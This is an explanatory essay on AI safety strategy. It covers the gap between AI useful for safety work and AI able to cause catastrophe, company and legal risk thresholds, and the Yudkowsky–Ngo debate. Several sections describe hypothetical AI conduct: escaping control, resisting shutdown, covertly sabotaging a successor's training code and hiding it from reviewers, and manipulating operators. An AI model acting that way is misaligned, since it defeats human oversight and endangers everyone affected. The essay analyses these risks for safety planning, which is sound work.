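# How wide the window is between usefully capable and dangerously capable AI

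## What the window is and how it could fail to help

The window between useful and dangerous AI is the range of ability in which an AI system can do transformative work but cannot yet cause a catastrophe. Its lower edge is the ability at which AI work becomes transformative for a stated purpose. Its upper edge is the ability at which an AI, or people using it, could cause a stated catastrophe despite the defences in place. Some plans for making AI safe rely on AI systems to do much of the hard work themselves, for example in medicine, cyber defence or alignment research (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend). These plans depend on whether AI becomes good enough for such work before it can cause a catastrophe, and on how long before.

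Suppose a company runs ten thousand copies of a model in its own data centre. The copies propose experiments on how training shapes a model's goals, then write and run the code, producing results that would have taken the company's human researchers twenty years. The model would seize its servers and spread across the internet if it could, but it is a mediocre hacker, other systems check its work, and the computers outside are hard to break into. It is inside the window because it does valuable research and can't escape, even though the company has no reason to trust it. If it were a much better hacker but otherwise the same, it might be outside the window.

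Capability means what a system can do, and alignment means how far it pursues what its developers and users intend. The imagined model has high capability but poor alignment. Elicitation is getting a model to show its full ability, which takes effort because a poor instruction or a clumsy setup can hide a real skill. An evaluation is a test of a model, and a dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether it has abilities that could contribute to severe harm. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI's help. Takeover is AI systems permanently depriving humanity of control over its future.

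### Carlsmith's sweet spot

In a 2025 essay, *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the window as a "sweet spot" in which two conditions hold. First, frontier AIs (the most capable in existence) can radically improve humanity's handling of AI risk, if people manage to elicit the ability. Second, given the countermeasures people have taken, disempowering humanity is "not an option" for those AIs, meaning they have no route to it with more than a trivial probability of success. That may be because defenders have blocked the routes, or because the AIs aren't the kind of system that pursues goals.

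Carlsmith thinks AI labour could help with more than alignment research. It could also harden the world's software against attack, forecast which systems will be dangerous, or help rival states negotiate and verify a slowdown. He allows that each use may have its own window, since helping with coordination may take less ability than helping with alignment research. Any estimate of the window's lower edge therefore needs to specify what the AI is supposed to be useful for.

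The upper edge of the window depends on the safeguards around an AI as well as on its abilities. Anthropic's release announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model under two names. Fable is available to anyone and carries strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is for organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields. In testing before release, the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, but what a malicious member of the public can get out of it depends on the safeguards.

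Carlsmith's second condition concerns takeover only. People might be able to cause a catastrophe with an AI's help long before any AI could take over by itself, so anyone who worries about both has to put the upper edge at whichever danger comes first. (How much harm makes a catastrophe is itself in dispute, and the answer moves the edge.)

Carlsmith reduces some safety strategies to five steps: get to the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, elicit the useful abilities, do a great deal of safety work with them, and hope that things are much better afterwards. If the world will tolerate only so much delay, there is a case for pausing inside this window, because a pause there provides AI labour as well as time. An earlier pause provides mostly human labour, and a later one leaves people working alongside systems that could already disempower them. Carlsmith doesn't think this settles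 the matter. The world's tolerance for delay may not be fixed, because early restraint could make later restraint easier by giving governments practice and building institutions. He also thinks that people who race toward dangerous capability while promising to stop at the last second deserve the scepticism they meet.

Carlsmith calls the range above the upper edge the "spicy zone". AIs there are able to disempower humanity, and people rely on them to choose not to. Below the edge, humanity can survive being wrong about a model's motives. AI labour can still improve safety in the spicy zone, but only if researchers have already made enough progress on shaping what AIs want and keep making it as the systems improve. Carlsmith expects, though he isn't certain, that restricting AIs' options won't be enough by itself to make superintelligent agents safe. If he is right, a world that builds such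 agents has to enter the zone sooner or later. The zone is far more dangerous when one copy of one model could take over by a dozen easy routes than when thousands of copies would have to coordinate on a single risky plan.

### How the window could fail

Carlsmith doesn't claim that the window will exist when people need it. By the time AIs can radically improve safety, they may also be able to disempower humanity, whatever countermeasures people have by then. As of early 2024, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, held a view close to this. On Carlsmith's reading, they expected AI labour to stay unhelpful or unsafe until humans, probably with enhanced minds, had made radical progress on alignment.

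His diagram of the no-window case puts the two edges at the same level. A footnote, which credits the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, adds that the upper edge might come before the lower one. That would be worse than a window of zero width, because developers would go through a period when their systems could cause a catastrophe but weren't yet much use for preventing one. Countermeasures would have to raise the upper edge above the lower one before any window opened.

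The window might also exist, but AI development might pass through it too quickly for it to help. Whether this happens depends on the size of the window, the default speed of progress, and whether developers can slow down if they try. Speed is a particular worry because an AI inside the window is probably also good at the research that makes AIs more capable, so it could shorten the time spent there. Carlsmith also raises the possibility that AIs will be able to automate capability research much earlier than safety work, in which case progress would already be accelerating when the window opened.

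Even a wide window that is crossed slowly may not help if people fail to elicit the useful abilities. Overseers may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad, and so unable to train or instruct a model to produce the good kind. Power-seeking AIs may also sabotage safety research while working properly on everything else. Carlsmith briefly mentions that people may not be able to tell when they are in the sweet spot, and that the companies that could use it may not invest enough in doing so.

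The right remedy depends on why the window fails to help. Better countermeasures raise the window's upper edge and can open a window where none existed, but they don't help a laboratory that can't judge the research its models produce. A pause makes a short window last longer but can't by itself create one.

### Wentworth's objection

All of this treats ability as a point on a single scale. The idea comes from the previous essay in the series, where Carlsmith describes each AI developer as having a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", which extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer's task is to keep the frontier inside the range. He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime, where the explorers need a lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it, and the restraint to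 wait until the way is clear.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objected to this picture in a comment on Carlsmith's essay. He accepted the single line for capability as an obvious simplification in a toy model, but the line for safety bothered him more. He argued that safety depends on much more than the AI's capability, and that the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be very different from the most capable one it could deploy safely with the coordination that real companies manage. In his view, no company of more than about ten people has ever done everything right in a new field. Each developer also has its own pair of lines, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Because the lines are far from independent, Wentworth saw no clear reason to treat their heights as separate quantities.

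Carlsmith replied that the earlier essay had already named several of these complications, including multiple developers, and that he had tried richer schemes but preferred the simple one. He agreed that the lines aren't independent, but still found it natural to think of risk as rising with frontier capability and of safety methods as having to keep up. According to a note in the earlier essay, the model also applies if capability has many dimensions, and the task then becomes staying out of unsafe regions of a space.

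The reply is a fair defence of a toy model, but it doesn't answer Wentworth's point about companies, which matters for any estimate of the window's width. A hurried company will get a narrower window than the one calculated for a developer that makes no mistakes, and a plan has to work in the narrower one. Wentworth also complained more broadly that the essay, especially its list of objections, sorts the worries people voice rather than the ways real systems would go wrong. Carlsmith conceded that this was a risk.

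The single line has another cost. By 2026 Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, was himself warning that it could mislead. Narrower or less agentic systems might deliver many of the benefits of the dangerous ones, and a scale that runs straight from weak to superintelligent leaves no place for them. (He had by then joined Anthropic, though he writes there for himself.)

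### Width in ability and width in time

Even if capability is measured on a single scale, the window's width can mean either the gap in ability between the useful and dangerous levels or the time AI development takes to cross that gap. The time determines how much work anyone gets done before AI becomes dangerously capable.

In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI introduced the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that makes the difference easy to see. The group's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* explains that models had been reaching top marks on one benchmark after another, so no single test could compare the best of them any longer. The index combines each model's scores on at least four benchmarks, out of more than three dozen, into one number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which uses item-response theory to estimate the difficulty of every test and the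 ability of every model together. Two models that have never taken the same test can still be placed on a common scale if each shares a test with some third model. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point has meaning only relative to those anchors, so ten points is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025.

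Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the top score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. Models not trained to do this had improved by 6 points a year.

Suppose, for illustration, that the two edges of the window are 10 points apart in ability. The time needed to cross it is that width divided by the pace of progress. The same 10-point window takes about 8.6 months to cross at 14 points a year and 4.3 months at double that pace, and would have taken 20 months at the old pace of 6 points a year.

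Actual releases fit the arithmetic reasonably well. GPT-5 stood at 150 in August 2025, and the first model above 160, GPT-5.5 Pro, came out eight and a half months later. A doubling of the pace is also plausible, since the pace has already more than doubled, from 6 points a year to 14. Progress is also uneven. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, when the line fitted in September projected about 168. The six-point difference equals about five months of progress at 14 points a year, and more than half of the imaginary window.

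The upper edge can also move. If defenders raised it by 4 points a year (another invented number), a frontier rising 14 points a year would gain on it by only 10, and the same window would last a year. If defenders raised it by 14 points a year, the frontier would never reach it. This is the arithmetic behind Carlsmith's hope that AI labour spent on safety can keep pace with AI labour spent on capability.

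The index can't show where either edge of the window lies, because it averages over abilities that may matter very differently for research and for harm. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits it into four axes. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

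Public scores also trail the best systems in existence. Lifland (2026), in *Seth Lifland's Shortform*, pointed out in December that Anthropic had referred to an internal model that scored 186.3 on AECI, a separate scale on which the best public model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. A model capable of attempting a takeover could do so from inside the company that built it. That danger begins with the internal model, so an outsider who watches the public index will notice it late.

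## What counts as catastrophe, and how the choice moves the upper edge

Takeover is the most extreme harm that could mark the top of the window, and an AI would need a great many skills to achieve it. It would need fewer to cause other harms, such as building a successor that could take over, helping people make weapons that kill on a mass scale, enabling large cyberattacks, or speeding up AI research until society can't keep up. These harms require different abilities, so a model can be past the upper edge for one and far short of it for another.

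Companies and lawmakers have already set capability thresholds for most of these harms. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards.

### How much harm counts

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own rules for the most serious risks, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident. Those figures come from SB 53, which also counts serious injuries toward the 50. This legal threshold is at least twenty times lower in deaths and a hundred times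 lower in money than the Preparedness Framework's. When OpenAI (2026) introduced the governance framework in May, it kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July, uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with no figure attached, and gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. For new biological and chemical weapons, it specifies consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19, which killed millions. An attack that killed a hundred people would meet SB 53's definition but fall far short of that level.

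The EU code names four kinds of risk: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. It leaves developers to define tiers of capability within them. Any similarity between the company and legal texts is partly due to the companies writing theirs first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

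### Takeover, and building a successor that could take over

In a takeover, AI systems cause the catastrophe themselves. They would have to escape the control of the people who run them, obtain computers and money, and keep running while people tried to switch them off. OpenAI's top tier for loss of control is close to this. It describes a model that is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects and can work alone for long periods, and monitoring can't reliably detect when it evades human control. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The Preparedness Framework lists the ability to survive, replicate and resist shutdown only as a "research category", which means that OpenAI studies it but hasn't set a threshold for it. Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for takeover as such.

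The legal threshold for loss of control is much lower than takeover. OpenAI's governance framework counts autonomous conduct as loss of control if it would be murder, assault, extortion or theft when done by a human. A model that stole two billion dollars on its own initiative would qualify.

An AI that helps train its replacement could do lasting damage even if people later deleted it. It could slip a change into the training code that makes the next model pursue goals nobody chose. To do this, it would need skill in machine learning, access to the training process, and a way to keep the change hidden. It wouldn't need to break out of a data centre or hold off a government, because its successor would do that.

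Anthropic's threshold for this danger covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. Such a system meets the threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. The sabotage would generally have to go unnoticed to be irreversible. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used inside AI companies. These systems could tamper with the training of their successors and with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

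Reliance and access depend on the company, so a model could cross this threshold in the week its developer lets it edit training code, without any change in the model itself. The limits of the model's abilities still matter. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) treats misalignment in high-stakes settings as a separate threat, and the first claim in its safety argument is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

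### Weapons and cyber attacks

When people misuse an AI to make weapons, they supply the intent, labor and materials. The AI only has to supply what they lack, so it doesn't need its own goals or the ability to act alone. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI than with the other tools they already have.

Anthropic and OpenAI both separate known weapons from new ones. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches OpenAI's equivalent, called High capability, if it gives a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year is important because a long run of small improvements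 might never register as uplift if evaluators compared each model only with the one before.

Anthropic's threshold for new weapons assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. A model meets it if the team could use the model, from design through release, in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. A model meets OpenAI's higher threshold, Critical, if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering of a biological threat without human intervention once people connect it to the right equipment. Anthropic's table has no equivalent of the second condition.

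The wording of these thresholds also changes. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, according to its log of policy revisions (Anthropic, 2026). In May 2026, it revised the threshold for new weapons to more closely match the threat it had in mind. Such a revision can change whether a model meets the threshold, even if the model hasn't been retrained.

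Large-scale cyber harm can come from people using an AI or from an AI acting alone. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it removes bottlenecks that limit attackers today, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human guiding it. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) explains the threshold in connection with Astra, the first model the company placed above it.

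Anthropic's table has no row for cyber attacks, although the company limits what the public can do with its models in that field. A model that is excellent at hacking but knows no biology could therefore cross a threshold at OpenAI while staying below every misuse threshold in Anthropic's policy.

Cyber skill also matters for takeover, since an AI could use it to escape oversight. OpenAI warns that a model able to act over long periods and get past its sandbox or monitoring could undermine the company's ability to track all other risks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, pointed out that cyber was the only category whose threshold triggered safeguards against misalignment. Its author was moderately worried about where OpenAI had set that threshold.

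### AI research that outruns society

The last danger is that a developer's staff use AI to do AI research and new abilities arrive faster than anyone can test them or prepare for them. This requires no attacker, only an AI skilled in research and engineering, which doesn't need to deceive anyone, survive a shutdown or know anything about weapons. Anthropic includes this danger partly because all the others could then develop very quickly.

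Anthropic's policy treats the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. The acceleration counts only if the pace is double the fastest sustained rate the company has seen without significant AI help, measured over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration.

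Doubling here means two years of progress in one. Suppose a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms that use it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Because gains multiply, a year at double the pace brings a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling what each researcher gets done might not double the pace, since twice the input doesn't always produce twice the progress.

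OpenAI's Critical threshold is higher, requiring either a superhuman research-scientist agent or an improvement equal to a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If both companies started from the Epoch Capabilities Index's recent pace, the imaginary 10-point window would last a little over four months at double speed and about seven weeks at OpenAI's fivefold speed. OpenAI also has an earlier threshold, High, at which the model's effect is like giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

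Even a precise definition leaves room for argument. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) covered an outside analysis that put Anthropic's pace at about twice that of a year earlier. This differs from the policy's comparison, because AI may already have been contributing a year earlier. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nonetheless concluded from the analysis that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold.

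Both companies measure how fast research moves, but the danger also depends on how fast everyone else can respond. If governments could test a new model in a week and fix what it exposed in a month, society could cope with a faster pace than it can now.

### Why thresholds sit below the harm

A model can cross a threshold without making a catastrophe likely. Even if it can teach a novice to make a weapon, a disaster still requires a novice who wants to make one, the necessary materials, and safeguards that fail. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

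Developers have good reason to set thresholds low, because a test reveals only the abilities that testers managed to elicit, and someone may bring out more later with better tools. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has sometimes counted a threshold as crossed, even without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed it. OpenAI took this approach to Astra in August (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). By 1 September, after more tests, the company believed that Astra did meet the threshold.

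Safeguards also take time to build. By the time a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, the company should have made significant progress on the security and safety research it will need at Critical. Models also keep improving between tests, so an early version of Anthropic's policy included a safety margin equal to a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic later acknowledged that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict such margins with confidence.

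A company can even declare a threshold met in anticipation. Anthropic's test for acceleration is based on what the company "observe[s] or expect[s]". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that in November 2026 Anthropic declared the threshold met because of what it expected from future models, not what it had seen from current ones.

This caution makes a declared crossing weaker evidence of where the upper edge lies. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its research threshold was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it liked. A company that declares a crossing at that point may be doing so because of the limits of its tests. A low threshold for one harm also doesn't guarantee caution about another. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework focuses on harms to thousands of people, so a model could help somebody kill sixty people before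 reaching any of the framework's thresholds.

### One system under five definitions

A hypothetical system answers laboratory questions as well as a top virologist and finishes software tasks that take a skilled programmer a day. It can't stop its operators from shutting it down. It runs only on its developer's servers, and for now it answers anyone who asks, with no safeguards.

The system is far below the upper edge if catastrophe means takeover. It might do harm before anyone switched it off, but it couldn't keep control against people who wanted control back.

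The description doesn't establish whether the system could build a dangerous successor. If the system only answers customers, it has no access to the next model's training. If the developer has it write training code that nobody reviews closely, the ability to do day-long programming tasks may be enough to plant a harmful change. Its weakness at resisting shutdown would then offer no protection. The developer most needs to know whether the system can hide such a change from reviewers, and success at ordinary software tasks doesn't reveal that.

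A model that answers questions as well as a top virologist is probably past the edge for known biological weapons, because a novice using it is close to the case both companies describe. But good answers may not be enough to make a novice's experiment work. It is less clear whether the model is past the edge for new weapons, because Anthropic's threshold covers the whole path from design to release, and expert knowledge of virology is only part of that.

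For cyber harm, it might reach OpenAI's High threshold if it can program well enough to automate attacks on reasonably protected targets. Nothing in the description suggests that it could break into many hardened systems by itself, which the Critical threshold requires.

For AI research, it looks much like the mid-career engineer in OpenAI's High threshold. It probably couldn't replace a whole research staff, whose work includes months-long projects and decisions about what to study. Whether it could double the pace of progress depends on how many copies the company can afford to run and how much of the research breaks down into day-long tasks.

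Someone who fears only takeover would place this system well below the upper edge, while a public-health official would place it above. They could disagree about whether the window had closed even if they agreed on every test result.

### How the edge moves while the model stays the same

Official thresholds mostly describe a model without its safeguards. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" as those at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody acts to reduce that risk. Better safeguards don't change such a threshold, but they raise the upper edge of the window, because that edge takes defences into account.

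Suppose the imaginary system's developer adds classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for help with weapons, and gives vetted virologists a separate way in. If the screening holds, the system is back inside the window for biological weapons, and the virologists keep most of its value. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, makes the general point: whether people can misuse an AI for a cyber attack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. (Dario Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive.)

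Better testing also raises the upper edge if a developer finds and closes holes in its safeguards before others find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal of finding ways around the company's chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its public bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the weaknesses they find. Anthropic met the goal in October 2026 with an automated system, which it had compared with bounties on its biological-weapons classifiers.

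These measures do little about the other dangers. Neither screening the public's questions nor delaying a release stops a model from sabotaging its successor or speeding up its developer's research. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported in November that Anthropic had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Such a pause keeps new abilities from malicious customers, but it alone doesn't restrict what a company does with a model internally. For internal use, closer review of the model's code and less access to training would do more to raise the upper edge.

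Classifiers also offer no protection against a thief who copies the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because the thief could run it without screening. Anthropic therefore recommends stronger security as the danger grows. At its threshold for known weapons, it asks for precautions against opportunistic theft. For new weapons, it suggests protection roughly equal to the fourth of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. Once AI can automate research, Anthropic recommends defences against the most capable states and malicious insiders, with controls that bind even the company's chief executive.

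If a developer publishes the weights, everyone gets what the thief would have taken. Anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. The imaginary system would again be past the edge for known biological weapons, and would stay there unless society found other defences. It would still be short of takeover, because whoever ran a copy could switch it off. But no single operator could switch off every copy, so the margin would be smaller.

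For misuse, the upper edge that matters to the public is the lowest one among the available models. Even if a careful developer keeps its own weights secure, another company may offer the same ability with weaker safeguards. Anthropic gives this as its reason for changing its policy in 2026. It had previously committed to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, arguing that if careful companies paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

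Defences outside the model also protect against the carelessness of developers. Patched software resists attack no matter which model the attacker uses, and a vaccine works no matter who made the pathogen. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that cyber defenders have a brief advantage and should use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can easily get the same abilities. Each weakness they fix in that time raises the upper edge for every model, including those released without safeguards.

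## The argument that useful research needs dangerous abilities

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that the window doesn't exist for the purpose that matters most. He set out much of his case in September 2021, in two online conversations with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher who thought AI might do a great deal of alignment research before it could take over the world. In 2022 Yudkowsky extended the case in a list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) will kill everyone.

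The argument has four premises:

1. Saving the world from AI takes a very powerful act, one that stops everybody else from building an AI that would destroy it.
2. An AI that can make such an act succeed has to search for plans that work across many parts of the real world.
3. A search good enough to find those plans can also find plans for disempowering or killing people.
4. Training an AI until it can solve the useful problems also gives it the ability to solve the dangerous ones.

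If all four are true, the useful work begins in what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone". An AI capable enough to save the world is then also capable enough to end it, and its makers have to rely on its motivations to keep it from doing so.

Yudkowsky never reduced his view to four lines, and he objected when readers called parts of it his main idea. He was answering Ngo's doubts, and a different sceptic would have drawn out different points. His whole argument is also about what happens by default. He thinks that almost any mixture of abilities is possible in principle, and that engineers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months. He worries about the kind of system that present methods are likely to produce first.

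### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky expected that, even if much else went well, there would be a period of three months to two years when only a few developers had AGI. After that, too many would have it, and one of them would run it at a strength that nobody could control. In his view, one of the first developers therefore has to use its AGI to stop the rest, which he calls a pivotal act. His usual example is an AI that designs microscopic self-copying machines and releases them to melt every GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI. He thinks every real candidate is politically unmentionable, so he uses this example, which he doesn't recommend carrying out, as a mild overestimate of the power that the real act would need.

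He argues that if people could carry out a gentler proposal without AGI, they could do it now. He knows of nothing people could do now that would save the world, so he concludes that saving it must require abilities humans lack. A weak AI may be perfectly safe, but it would not prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

This premise puts the lower edge of the window very high. Most people would call an AI that discovered a new class of antibiotics transformative, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't imply that such an AI would have to be able to take over. When Ngo remarked that AI already outperformed humans at quite a few tasks without being able even to try to seize the world, Yudkowsky immediately agreed. He denies only that an AI could be capable enough to stop everyone else from causing a catastrophe without being dangerously capable itself.

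Ngo offered two acts that might need less power. AI could help to monitor every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to work on a joint one without fearing a secret race. Or it could produce arguments and demonstrations alarming enough that governments held development back. Yudkowsky answered that real governments wouldn't accept monitoring strict enough to work, and that AI contributed little to that plan anyway. Arguments compelling enough to move governments would, in his view, amount to superhuman manipulation, which he considers about the worst ability to try to make safe. (Others reject the demand for a single decisive act altogether.)

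Later that month, Ngo wrote out how much effort each political measure might take, comparing them with efforts such as the Apollo programme and the world wars, and decided that he had been too optimistic about governments when the debate began. He had also found Yudkowsky's arguments about planning less convincing than he expected. On balance, he now thought the risk was higher than he had before the debate.

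Ngo's broadest reply was that there may be a lot of space between human-level intelligence and the level at which an AI would take over, since humans are general intelligences and no human can destroy the world alone. Yudkowsky doubted that this space would be useful. He couldn't think of anything a mind barely smarter than a human could do to change the outcome, except build a safe AGI, which he thought would be incredibly hard to entrust to an AI. He also expected fewer than five years between AI of roughly human ability and AI that would destroy the world if somebody turned it up.

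The exchange shows that the argument depends heavily on the demand for a pivotal act. Whenever Ngo described a range in which AI would be both capable and safe, Yudkowsky could reply that no AI in that range would stop the next developer from building a dangerous one. Someone who rejects that demand can accept much of what Yudkowsky says about intelligence and still believe that AI can be useful before it is dangerous.

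### Searching for plans that work

The next two premises concern the thinking an AI has to do to bring about a large change in the world. Yudkowsky uses "consequentialism" to mean choosing actions by their predicted results, not the moral theory of that name. The world is complicated enough that a plan soon fails unless it somehow takes account of obstacles and routes around them.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI who moderated the conversations, illustrated this with a plan for founding a company that makes whoever follows it rich and admired almost every time. To be so reliable, the plan would need good methods for spotting competitors and exploiting their weak points. Soares thought it would be frightening even if a system with no goals of its own had written it. He compared such plans to a laser that refocuses itself in fog and gets past mirrors. A human who tries to switch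 the system off is another obstacle, like the fog. People want an AI whose plans overcome every obstacle except humans, which Soares called a very unnatural sort of object.

Yudkowsky therefore thinks the danger comes from the work itself and depends little on how a machine does it. Ngo proposed a planner that only writes plans for hypothetical situations and leaves humans to decide whether to use them. Yudkowsky allowed that this might be somewhat safer, but said that anyone could give the planner a description of the actual world as its hypothetical situation and get powerful plans for reality. Ngo also wondered whether training could produce a system that spent 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the solution. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that designs microscopic machines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators.

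Ngo's main objection to this part of the argument was that an AI's understanding may advance faster than its agency, by which he meant having large-scale motivations and being able to pursue them over a long time. A system trained mostly to predict and answer questions could come to understand science better than any human without ever learning to act on the world. GPT-3, the language model both men had in mind, could already do a range of reasoning tasks with very little agency. Ngo imagined a research AI that runs experiments well for hours or days but loses track of what it is doing after a week, because nobody had trained it to remember for longer.

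Yudkowsky considered limiting a model's memory an obvious but unreliable precaution. He recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase. But his reply now looks weak because it depends on developers leaving agency out, and they have since trained their models to work alone on long tasks, which makes the models more useful. If developers had chosen otherwise, understanding might still have advanced faster than agency, but a gap that they are working to close offers little protection.

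Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, joined the discussion in November 2021 and took a position between the two. He agreed that high-impact plans need this kind of reasoning and that it is frightening. But he expected AI to move towards it gradually, as shallow rules of thumb became less shallow, whereas he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change. He also thought that measures such as having an AI state its plans without executing them would raise the level of intelligence at which disaster follows. In his view this wouldn't solve the problem, but it might open a window in which somebody could carry out a pivotal act first.

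### Red cars and blue cars

The fourth premise is that training a system to be very good at one task also gives it closely related abilities. Yudkowsky compares this to training a system to drive red cars very well. Never showing it a blue car won't leave it unable to drive one, because whatever it learns that works for red cars will be very close to what works for blue ones. Its makers might try to build a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. That would be an achievement in alignment, since the system would still have the ability.

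Yudkowsky's evidence is human evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains later built nuclear power stations, which selection had never rewarded. Humans have a visual cortex but no special brain region for designing cars. Yudkowsky had made a similar argument in 2008 against the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training in many fields. By 2021 he thought GPT-3 had turned out more general, and simpler in design, than even he had argued for.

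Ngo drew the opposite lesson from evolution. It hardly optimised human brains for science, but optimised them a great deal for surviving in a harsh environment and gaining power over other people. He argued that an AI trained on science would get the reverse, so it should be significantly easier to build an AI as good as Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world. In his written follow-up, he imagined a species with no more general intelligence than a chimpanzee, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival. He claimed that it would do science better than humans.

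Yudkowsky granted that science is easier in a sense. But he thought that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how far one ability can advance without the other. Ngo pointed out the opposite bias, that people who don't know how abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, saying that somebody who had never heard of eyes and ears might assume that every thinking creature must both see and hear. Beth Barnes, who later founded the evaluator METR, had a more specific doubt about Ngo's chimpanzee comparison. She said that predicting the world and influencing it might share far more subtasks than chimpanzee life and science do.

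We can't tell from either bias which estimate is right. The comparison with cars is persuasive because paint has nothing to do with driving, but science and takeover differ in what they demand. Takeover involves rivals who fight back, secrets to keep, and no second chance, and a researcher can be brilliant without being good at handling any of that. The comparison illustrates what it would mean for two abilities to be inseparable, but experiments can help to answer whether these two are inseparable in trained systems.

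### Why "solve alignment" comes last on the list

When first asked to name a pivotal act, Ngo chose making progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky said that anyone who could do that safely would be wiser to carry out some other pivotal act first, with less advanced alignment. He considers such alignment work more dangerous than even engineering microscopic machines, which he calls lethally dangerous.

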